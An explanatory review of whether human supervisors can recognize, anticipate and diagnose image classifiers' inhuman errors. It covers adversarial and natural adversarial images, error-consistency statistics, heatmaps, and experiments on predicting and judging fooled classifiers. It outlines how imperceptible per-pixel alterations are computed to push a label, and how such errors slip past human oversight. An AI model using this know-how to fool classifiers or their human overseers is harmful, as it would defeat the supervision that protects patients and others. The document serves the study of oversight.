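# Whether human supervisors can recognize and diagnose inhuman machine misclassifications

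## What it takes to catch a machine's mistake

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of labels. Hospitals use classifiers to read X-rays, and armed forces use them to identify vehicles and aircraft. Because classifiers make mistakes, the organizations that run them often appoint people to supervise them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces an AI system's risks, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they judge it necessary. Detecting errors is one part of oversight. According to the paper, successful oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work.

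Some of a classifier's mistakes are ones many people would also make, such as taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. Others are inhuman errors, which a person looking at the same input would not make. These often come from patterns in the picture that people ignore or cannot see. Even so, whether a human supervisor will miss the errors depends on what the supervisor has to do and what information they have.

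### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a table of numbers, with one number each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. A common input size, 224 by 224 pixels, gives 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces one score for every possible label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that sum to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If "bus" scores 5, "truck" 2 and "ostrich" 1, the shares are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The program returns the label with the largest share and reports that share as its confidence. This confidence reflects how far the top score is above the others, and it can be very high even when the label is wrong.

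Engineers set the weights by training the network on a large collection of labelled photographs. After each batch, they adjust the weights slightly so that the right labels gain a larger share. This strengthens any pattern that goes with the right label in the training photographs, even one that people don't use or can't see.

Somebody makes or alters an adversarial image so that a classifier mislabels it. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that have the same effect, and they illustrate the visible kind of pattern. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of these photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded pictures from public websites, discarded any that either of two standard networks labelled correctly or nearly so, and checked the rest by eye. For dragonflies, they kept 80 of 81,413 pictures. A network not used in the selection labelled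 about 2% of the collection correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers of the time scored above 90% on normal photographs of the same kinds of object.

Some mistakes recurred because classifiers relied on spurious cues, which are features that accompanied the right answer in the training data but are unrelated to it. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds because each pair had so often appeared together in training. Colour also misled the networks into classifying a black and white dragonfly as a skunk. One network labelled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face.

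Other patterns are invisible to people. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that it looked unchanged, yet a network that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered version "ostrich". For each of the 150,528 numbers that make up the image, an attacker can calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the score for "ostrich", then change the number in the direction that raises the score, by an amount too small to notice. Each change has little effect, but all of them raise the score, so their effects add up.

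In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that a classifier's mistakes on imperceptibly altered images can come from patterns that carry real information about the label but that people can't see. In their main experiment, they altered training photographs imperceptibly until a classifier gave each one a wrong label, then relabelled each photograph with that wrong label. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and cats marked as ships. Yet a new network trained on it labelled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance. Learning from the visible content of the training pictures would have led the network to wrong answers, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, which go with a label in ordinary photographs but can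 be reversed by a tiny change to the picture.

### Anticipating, recognizing and diagnosing

A supervisor can fail at three tasks. Anticipating an error means foreseeing that the classifier will make it. Someone who knows that the training photographs of shovels were full of snow might predict that the classifier will label a snowy field "shovel" even when there is no shovel in it. Recognizing an error means noticing that an output is wrong, as anyone would who saw the candle labelled "jack-o'-lantern". Diagnosing an error means identifying its cause, for example by working out that the classifier labelled the dragonfly a skunk because of the insect's colouring.

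Recognizing a machine's mistake, finding its cause and predicting it are separate tasks, and a person can succeed at one but fail at another. Anyone who sees the altered photograph of the bus beside the label "ostrich" knows at once that the label is wrong. But nobody could find the cause by looking, because the alteration is invisible, and nobody would predict "ostrich" from the picture alone. In other cases the cause is visible but the mistake is hard to recognize. A person who cannot read X-rays can see a hospital's tag on one, but has no way of telling that the diagnosis it led to is mistaken.

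It is also easy to feel certain of a wrong diagnosis. Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of pictures to arrive at their explanations, which are plausible. But to confirm that snow caused the classifier to label a particular picture "shovel", someone would have to remove the snow and run the classifier again. Other errors are hard to explain even plausibly. In a video of a swimming alligator, the label changed between frames to unrelated things, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Any viewer could tell that those labels were wrong without knowing what caused them.

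The natural adversarial images do not show how often machine errors are this obvious, because the researchers deliberately chose kinds of objects that would be glaring to confuse and kept only pictures they could label themselves. A general answer requires comparing the errors that people and machines make on the same pictures.

### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this, which they call error consistency. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare the answers of two raters. Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Kappa gives the agreement beyond what their accuracies alone would produce, as a share of the most there could be:

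κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are right with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same items, and a kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

If a person and a machine are each right 90% of the time, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. With a kappa of 0.5, their observed agreement is 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.91, and the four possible outcomes divide as follows.

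| Outcome | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Only the machine wrong | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the person wrong | 9% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |

The machine errs on 10% of items whether its errors are independent of the person's or correlated with them at a kappa of 0.5. The person knows the right answer for nine out of ten of the machine's errors in the first case, but for fewer than half in the second. Inhuman errors are therefore easier to catch than humanlike ones, because supervisors are least able to catch errors they would also have made.

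All this holds only if the person judges the same input as the machine and does so independently. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved that, for two equally accurate observers, kappa equals the share of answers that one copies from the other while answering the rest independently. In the example, copying half the answers gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of items on which both are wrong. The copying is a mathematical device in their proof, but a supervisor can actually copy the machine's answers. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence, and a person who gives way to it and adopts the machine's label also adopts its errors, however inhuman they are. Accepting machine advice when it is wrong is usually called over-reliance.

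### How humanlike current models' errors are

In 2020, image classifiers' errors had little in common with people's. Geirhos and colleagues tested both on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network.

Larger networks have closed part of the gap. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used a benchmark of 17 sets of distorted or stylized pictures. People score 0.43 on it for agreement with one another, while OpenCLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web, scored 0.28 for agreement with people. Blurring the pictures first raised the network's score to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, matching human accuracy. Participants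 saw each picture for a fifth of a second. According to the researchers, human vision discards much fine detail at that speed, so blurring removed information that the network had been using and people had not.

More accurate networks are not necessarily more humanlike. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, covered photographs with stickers, broke them into mosaics and distorted them in other ways unlikely to occur on the web. The best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, but kappa between networks and people ranged only from about 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded distortions by how difficult people find them and found that one person's mistakes generally predicted another person's better than they predicted a network's. This second study tested older, openly available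 networks.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including commercial models that accept both images and text, on 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average of ten human observers, but only four of these also reached the human level of error consistency, which was 0.489 on these pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.510, while the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.389. So some recent models err on much the same silhouettes as people do, but a newer version of a model may do so less than its predecessor.

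Eighty pictures is a small sample. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, and they calculated that even with 400 the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2, which is as large as the gap between the two Claude models. They found that the general gap between people and machines holds up in older data, but that many of the reported differences between models are noise. Silhouettes also lack texture, background and fine detail, the features most often suspected of causing inhuman errors, so a model that shares people's difficulties with silhouettes might still err differently from people on full photographs. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) gives some support for this, with evidence that recent models sometimes use different regions of a picture than people do when describing a scene.

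If two observers are each right 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, the person would be right on about 65% of the machine's errors at a kappa of 0.28, and on about 37% at a kappa of 0.589. These figures are illustrations, since a supervisor with time to look at a clear picture will do better than someone who glimpses a distorted one. Kappa also understates what a supervisor can catch, because it ignores which wrong label each observer chose, and someone who mistakes the bus for a truck will still reject the label "ostrich".

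### Hits and false alarms

A supervisor must reject a machine's wrong outputs without also rejecting its right ones. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the supervisor rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs they reject.

Suppose a classifier produces 100 labels, of which 10 are wrong. One supervisor rejects 5 of the wrong labels and 9 of the 90 right ones, for a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A second supervisor, whom a colleague has warned that the machine is unreliable, rejects 8 of the wrong labels and 72 of the right ones, so both rates are 80%. Rejecting four out of every five labels at random would do just as well. If an experiment reported only the hit rate, the warning would seem to have helped. Psychologists guard against this with a sensitivity score, d′, which converts both rates into distances on a normal curve and subtracts one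 from the other. The first supervisor's d′ is about 1.28, and the second's is zero.

The rates also limit how much people can learn from disagreeing with a machine. In the earlier example, the person and the machine are each right 90% of the time and err independently. If there are only two labels and the person rejects every machine label he or she disagrees with, the hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. Half of the rejections are still mistakes, because the table above has as many items on which only the person is wrong as items on which only the machine is wrong.

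As a machine becomes more accurate, a larger share of its supervisor's rejections are mistaken. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the supervisor is still right 90% of the time, then among 1,000 labels the supervisor correctly rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 99 of the 990 right ones. Only one rejection in twelve is justified. A supervisor who discovers this may reasonably start to defer to the machine, and will then accept its rare errors too. This problem doesn't arise with errors as blatant as labeling a bus an ostrich, because people who see a bus are sure that it is one.

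### What a heatmap adds

Designers often try to help supervisors with a heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output. One common method is to cover a small patch of the image, run the classifier again and record how far the score for the chosen label drops, then repeat this for every other patch. The other uses the same kind of calculation as an adversarial attack to work out how strongly the score would respond to a slight change in each pixel, or in each region of one of the network's later layers, and colours the image accordingly.

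Either way, the heatmap marks locations in the image. If it highlights only the snow, a supervisor has good reason to suspect a spurious cue. If it highlights the bus itself, the supervisor still cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the bus's shape, its colour or an invisible pattern spread across it. A heatmap cannot make an imperceptible feature perceptible. It may also misrepresent the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that some visualization methods that had seemed helpful later proved misleading. Heatmaps are thus mainly relevant to diagnosing errors, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they help people recognize errors.

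### In the loop and on the loop

What a supervisor can do about an error depends on their place in the process. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two roles by their causal effect. The process produces no decision without the person in the loop, but it runs without the person on the loop, who is able to redirect it. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, whereas a widely used scale of automation published in 2000 places the two arrangements at neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

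When a supervisor moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, the system no longer stops if the supervisor looks away, and its errors go through with everything else. The time available matters as well. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking while it is under way and can only adjust the settings beforehand. A supervisor in that position would have to anticipate an error, because by the time they recognized it, they could no longer correct it.

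Baum and Laux point out that someone who must approve every decision, but clicks "approve" without thinking, is in the loop yet oversees nothing, so a well-prepared person on the loop may offer more protection. They also hold that effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system. The photograph of the bus makes such an assessment possible, because it lets a supervisor judge the object without relying on the classifier. A supervisor who sees only the word "ostrich" on a screen has no way to notice even an obvious error. Whether a person on the loop can see a targeting system's errors therefore depends heavily on what else that person has to look at, and for how long.

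## Guessing what a fooled classifier saw

If supervisors could predict a classifier's mistakes, they would know in advance which outputs to check. Since 2019, psychologists have disagreed over whether ordinary people can do this. Much of the dispute concerns adversarial images, where a classifier's answers least resemble a person's.

### The guessing game

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. In seven of them, they told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and said the pictures shown had produced such answers. Participants had to guess which answer the machine had given. In the other experiment, the researchers did not mention the machine and asked what each picture was.

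Many of the pictures were fooling images, meaningless patterns that a classifier labels as familiar objects. An evolutionary algorithm had produced them by repeatedly altering patterns until AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, labelled them with high confidence. AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel", for instance. Their creators had called the patterns "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing any people, and Zhou and Firestone set out to check the claim.

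In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images one at a time, each with AlexNet's label and a second label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

A random foil can be easy to rule out. Someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob may pick "bagel" only because bagels are golden. Zhou and Firestone raised this worry and, in their next experiment, replaced the random foil with AlexNet's second choice, which was "pretzel" for the blob. Most participants still preferred AlexNet's first choice more often than not. The researchers then put all 48 labels on the screen at once, and 88% of participants still beat chance.

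The remaining experiments used other kinds of adversarial image:

- For pictures resembling coloured television static, participants saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, and picked the matching picture from eight patches of static.
- For handwritten digits that a network misread after an attacker had changed some pixels, they guessed which digit the network had reported, leaving aside the one they could plainly see.
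- For photographs with a small disturbance in one corner, they chose between the network's label and a random foil. One of these disturbances had led a network to label a subway train "milk can".
- For computer models of solid objects with an altered surface texture, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill", they made the same kind of choice after seeing the object from three angles.

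In every experiment, at least 81% of participants agreed with the machine more often than they would have by guessing. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can predict a machine's labels, including its wrong ones, better than researchers had usually assumed.

### Two ways of counting

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and objected that a participant can beat chance while disagreeing with the machine on nearly every image. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses matches the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. Someone who disagreed with the machine on 46 of the 48 images still counted as agreeing with it.

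Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would score on this measure. Each guess has a 1 in 48 chance of matching the machine's label, and the guesses are independent, so the numbers of matches follow a binomial distribution:

- No matches: (47/48)^48 ≈ 36.4% of participants
- Exactly one match: 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)^47 ≈ 37.2%
- Two or more matches: the remaining 26.4%

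Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%, so by this measure nearly half of a group that never saw the pictures would agree with the machine.

Dujmović and colleagues preferred to report mean agreement, the average share of images on which a participant chose the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone had given that figure only for their first experiment. The table compares it with the share of participants they counted as above chance.

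| Images and task | Mean agreement | Expected from guessing | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| Fooling images, machine's second choice as foil | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
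| Altered digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| Photographs with a disturbed corner, random foil | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| Solid objects, random foil | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

For the altered digits, 89% of participants counted as above chance, but on average they named the machine's digit only 16% of the time, about five percentage points better than guessing. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

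The journal eLife published the paper by Dujmović and colleagues with reviewers' comments on a draft, and one set of comments is evidently Firestone's. He replied that both measures are valid and that agreement is above chance on either. If 95% of the people on a diet lose weight, he argued, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if each of them loses very little. A score of 88% is also slightly more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against the 50% that readers would have assumed. Firestone added that the task with 48 labels was meant to be difficult, and that people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read every label.

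These replies rebut the claim that the images are totally unrecognizable, and one of the researchers behind that claim conceded to Zhou and Firestone that it might have been an overstatement. But a supervisor who wants to anticipate errors needs to know how often a guess will be right. People choosing from 48 labels guessed wrong nine times out of ten, and AlexNet itself chose from 1,000 labels.

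Trying to think like a machine made almost no difference to how often participants matched AlexNet. They matched it on 10.1% of images when guessing its answer and on 10.0% when saying what the picture was. Most likely, in both cases they chose the label that best fitted what they saw. If so, people can predict a classifier's error when it resembles the answer they would give if forced to choose, and they would do worst on the most inhuman errors.

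A blog post, *Adversarial Analysis of Zhou Firestone render* (2019), argues that people who guess correctly have inferred what made the machine go wrong, which doesn't show that they process images as the machine does. Supervisors don't need to do so, as long as their inferences are right. However, the participants had help that supervisors seldom get. They knew that the machine had answered oddly on every picture, and most of the experiments showed them its answer among a few alternatives.

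Supervisors are not told in advance that the next output is wrong, but the game contained only surprising answers. A false-alarm rate therefore cannot be calculated from it, and a participant who believed that the machine was always wrong would have done no worse. The game tested a form of anticipation and some diagnosis, but not recognition. Recognition would have been easy for many of these pictures anyway, such as the subway train labelled "milk can".

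### Labels that fit equally well

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants had made educated guesses from simple features such as colour and curvature. In the task with 48 labels, the most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's for three quarters of the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One that AlexNet labelled "chain-link fence" looked like a chain-link fence, and one it labelled "computer keyboard" contained repeating rectangles.

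To test their suspicion, they took ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each, the network's own and three foils chosen to share some visible feature with the picture. One image was a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano". Its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all things that can contain a glowing curve. Participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A separate group saw the same ten images with randomly drawn foils and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

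Firestone objected that the researchers had almost guaranteed this result by picking foils that looked right to them, since those foils would probably look right to other people too. Zhou and Firestone had also already shown that closer alternatives reduce agreement, and had never claimed that people would rank the machine's label first among 1,000.

That is a fair defence of what the 2019 paper concluded about human vision. It is less reassuring for a supervisor, because a working classifier can return any label on its list, including others that fit the picture as well as the one it chooses. A person who expects "something with a glowing curve" has narrowed the possibilities, perhaps enough to flag the picture as risky, but not enough to predict that the classifier will report a missile rather than a table lamp.

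In another experiment, the researchers took the five images that the evolutionary algorithm had produced for each label and asked 100 people which looked most and least like the named object. New participants then saw either the best or the worst image for each of ten labels, with random foils. They agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and significantly below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Participants who relied on their own impressions to predict which patterns the network would label a penguin would therefore have been misled.

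Zhou and Firestone had proposed that an attack will tend to produce images that look to people like the target if its alterations are visible and it fools many accurate networks. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 images that at least nine of ten networks had labelled identically. People again chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were chosen to fit the picture. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks, so they were evidently responding to something in the pictures, though not to whatever the networks had used.

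Agreement disappeared with a new set of noise images. The researchers started from random pixels and adjusted them step by step until AlexNet or ResNet-18, another standard network, classified each image as a particular object with more than 99% confidence. They showed 200 people three such images at a time, beside five photographs of an object, and asked which of the three contained that object. People did no better than the one in three expected from guessing, and no image drew significantly more correct choices than that.

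Firestone called this the most interesting part of the paper and accepted that people had performed at chance. His explanation was that human eyes cannot resolve patterns that a network receives directly as numbers. Zhou and Firestone had already limited their claims in a similar way in their 2019 paper. They cited a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after an attacker made tiny changes to every pixel, and they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it. In many copies of the image, the change is too small to alter any pixel displayed on a monitor.

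Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main reason, since networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and people easily see those changes. The disagreement matters for theories of vision and for deciding how to help supervisors. A sharper display or a magnified view might help with patterns near the limit of eyesight, but not with features that people can see and habitually disregard.

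Training might help with some visible patterns. Zhou and Firestone found that participants in the static experiment became more accurate as they went along, and suggested that familiarity could improve predictions. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen, so participants could also have improved by ruling out pictures they had already matched to other labels.

Another network may be able to predict errors of this kind better than a person can. Han and Zhang, in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained "mentor" networks to predict when other networks would err. The mentors learned especially well from mistakes on images with small adversarial changes, and could then predict errors on other kinds of images too. A supervisor who used a mentor would still need some way to tell when its warnings were mistaken.

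The networks tested by Zhou and Firestone and by Dujmović and colleagues all date from 2020 or earlier and had to choose a label from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. People can express this difference, but AlexNet had no label for "a golden blob that resembles a bagel". Many current models accept both images and text and can answer in sentences, so they could give that description. Some of them also make errors on silhouettes that are more like people's than other models' errors are, which suggests that their mistakes may be easier to guess. The percentages obtained with AlexNet therefore can't be assumed to apply to current models.

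### Photographs that nobody altered

A supervisor is more likely to see a misleading photograph than an evolved pattern. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone used natural adversarial images in *When will AI misclassify?* (2023). Their examples include a bird that a classifier might label a sundial because of its shadow, and a straw beach umbrella that it might label a broom.

In the first of five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would mislabel and which they would label correctly. This is closer to a supervisor's problem than the earlier game, because some of the machine's labels were now right. In the next three experiments, participants also predicted how the machines would mislabel the photographs. They must have done more than notice that a picture was an unusual example of its kind, because nobody could guess from that alone that a machine would label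 a beach umbrella "broom".

These four experiments offered a choice between two options. In the fifth, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, and people could still anticipate the errors. Of the experiments in the dispute, this one most resembles the work of a person on the loop. But the participants' whole task was to look for likely errors, whereas a supervisor may watch correct outputs for hours before an error appears.

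Nartker, Zhou and Firestone suggest that people have a sense of how hard a photograph is to classify. An organization could therefore ask supervisors to spend longer on pictures that seem difficult to them. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), explanations, particularly heatmaps, improved people's predictions of a classifier's mistakes.

Supervisors can use an image's apparent difficulty to predict errors only if they can see what makes it difficult. In natural adversarial images they often can, as with the straw in the umbrella. In the video of a swimming alligator that Hendrycks and colleagues described, the label jumped to "lynx" or "cliff" between frames that looked much alike. A viewer might have judged the whole video difficult, but could hardly have picked out the frames the classifier would mislabel. The imperceptibly altered school bus looks easy, so a supervisor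 who allocated attention by apparent difficulty would spend less time on it than on the others.

People may also misjudge how well they predict machines. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how accurately people predict an AI system's performance and other people's performance on the same task. Participants predicted the AI system's performance less accurately and were unaware of the difference. This is consistent with the findings on photographs, since people can beat chance at predicting a machine and still predict other people better. Supervisors who don't know that they predict machines less accurately have no reason to compensate by checking more outputs.

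### Pictures that sway people too

The experiments so far assume that the supervisor sees the object correctly. But an alteration that misleads the classifier might also mislead the person, which would raise the error consistency between the two and make the mistake harder to catch.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for such shared errors by giving people very little time to view each image. They added a first stage to each of ten networks that blurred images roughly as the human eye does away from the centre of vision, then altered photographs to mislead all ten at once. Both steps were meant to make the alterations more likely to affect people. The changes were large enough to notice on a screen, but a person with unlimited time would still name the same object.

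Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut short further processing of the image. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Some photographs were unaltered, and some had an alteration that pushed networks towards the wrong label. Others had the same kind of alteration turned upside down, which disturbed the picture about as much but hardly affected the networks. If people had made more mistakes simply because the pictures were messier, the upside-down alteration should have caused just as many.

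People were less accurate when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down or absent, although for photographs of spiders and snakes the difference from the upside-down version was borderline. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants did worse with the right-way-up alteration than with unaltered photographs, and 22 did worse with it than with the upside-down alteration.

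In a further test, neither of the answers participants could choose was correct. For example, they had to label an aeroplane as either a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the image to make networks report a dog. Participants were more likely than chance to choose the label that the alteration favoured, a bias that the messiness of the images alone could not explain. It was statistically significant only among faster responses. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the alteration had made them more confident.

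Dujmović and colleagues put the fall in people's accuracy at less than 10%, whereas the alterations fooled two networks that had not been used to design them between 57% and 89% of the time. On most of these pictures, then, even a person who had a fifteenth of a second to look would disagree with the fooled classifier. With unlimited time, people generally were not fooled. The experiment supports giving supervisors longer to look, but an exposure this short is an extreme case, and the experiment did not measure how the effect fades over the seconds that a hurried supervisor might have.

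Later work found that subtler changes also influence people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, give the example of an elephant that a network confidently mislabels as a clock after a slight alteration, which a person might dismiss as a flaw in the image. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, describe the result as evidence that even subtle changes designed to confuse computer vision can affect human perception. But people can be influenced without making the classifier's error. A person whose impression of the elephant has shifted slightly towards a clock will still call it an elephant and reject the classifier's label.

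## Judging a classifier's labels with and without heatmaps

Supervisors can usually see a classifier's label and have to decide whether it is right. They rarely have to predict it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well people make this decision with and without explanations, on ordinary photographs and on adversarial images. The participants were 320 members of the public, recruited online, and 11 machine-learning experts.

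### Five ways of presenting a label

Each participant saw a photograph, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, then said whether the label was right. The classifier was ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50. About half of the lay participants judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 categories of animals, household objects and other things. The others judged only photographs of dogs, from 120 breeds. Before each question, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three sample photographs of that category.

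The researchers assigned each person to one of five conditions, which differed in what else appeared on the screen:

- **Confidence only:** nothing more than the photograph, the label and the confidence score.
- **Grad-CAM:** a heatmap computed from one of the network's later layers.
- **Extremal perturbation:** a heatmap made by searching for the small part of the photograph, between 2.5% and 20% of its pixels, that keeps the score for the label as high as possible.
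- **Salient object:** a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object and takes no account of the classifier.
- **Similar images:** three training photographs from the category the classifier had named, chosen because the network's internal numbers for them were closest to those for the new photograph.

The salient-object heatmap was a control. If it helped people as much as the other heatmaps did, the benefit could not come from information about the classifier.

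Participants answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 more without it. Ten of the 40 were attention checks with obvious answers. The researchers excluded anyone who missed any of these checks in the ImageNet task, or more than two in the dog task, so the results come from people who were looking carefully.

### How the images were sorted

For each task, the researchers selected 450 images. The classifier had labelled 150 of them correctly and 150 wrongly, and the other 150 were photographs that the researchers had altered to make it err. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong. The researchers sorted the unaltered photographs by the classifier's confidence, with 50 in each of six groups:

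| Difficulty | Confidence when the label was right | Confidence when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80–100% | Below 30% |
| Medium | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Hard | Below 30% | 80–100% |

In the easy groups the confidence score points towards the correct decision, and in the hard groups it points away from it.

The researchers made the adversarial images by adjusting each photograph in 40 small steps, changing no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They had tried weaker attacks, but the classifier labelled most of those images correctly again once they were saved as JPEG files. Participants saw altered and unaltered images in random order, without being told which were which.

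### Results

The table gives the share of correct decisions over all images, then the share of wrong labels that people rejected on the adversarial images. For most of the adversarial images, the rates are calculated from the totals that Nguyen and colleagues published for all images and for unaltered images.

| Condition | ImageNet, all images | Dogs, all images | ImageNet, adversarial: wrong labels rejected | Dogs, adversarial: wrong labels rejected |
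|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 70% | 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 75% | 59% |
| Salient object | 72.1% | 61.7% | 72% | 67% |
| Similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% | 75% | 58% |

On ImageNet, people's accuracy in judging the classifier's labels did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap. People who saw which regions had influenced the classifier did about as well as people whose heatmap was unrelated to the classifier. People who saw similar images did significantly better than the Grad-CAM and salient-object groups.

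On dogs, by contrast, the similar-images group did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score, and so did the extremal-perturbation group. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label without looking would have scored about 67%, more than any group judging dogs.

A heatmap that marks the object more accurately is not necessarily more useful to the person reading it. For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object, and compared this with how often participants judged the label correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the others were negligible. Developers commonly rank heatmap methods by such matching scores.

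Machine-learning researchers who knew these techniques well did not benefit more from heatmaps than lay participants did. On ImageNet, five researchers with Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0% and six with similar images averaged 76.7%, both close to the corresponding lay groups. With so few experts, this comparison rules out only a large advantage. The task also required them to recognize birds, fish and kitchen utensils, whereas their expertise was in classifiers.

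### Catching an error without seeing its cause

On ImageNet, participants shown similar images rejected 75% of the wrong labels on adversarial images, and those shown only the confidence score rejected 71%. The alterations that fooled the network did not make one object look like another to people. In one example, an attack led the classifier to label a bee eater, a slender bird, as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked, so a participant could reject the label without knowing that anyone had altered the photograph.

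People rejected more of the wrong labels on adversarial images than on unaltered ones. With only the confidence score to help them, they rejected 71% on adversarial ImageNet images and 61% on unaltered ones. For dogs, the figures were 68% and 42%. A likely reason is that the classifier's ordinary mistakes tend to involve things that look alike, whereas an attack can push the label further from the truth. The researchers used attacks to produce the obviously wrong labels they needed for the attention checks in the dog task.

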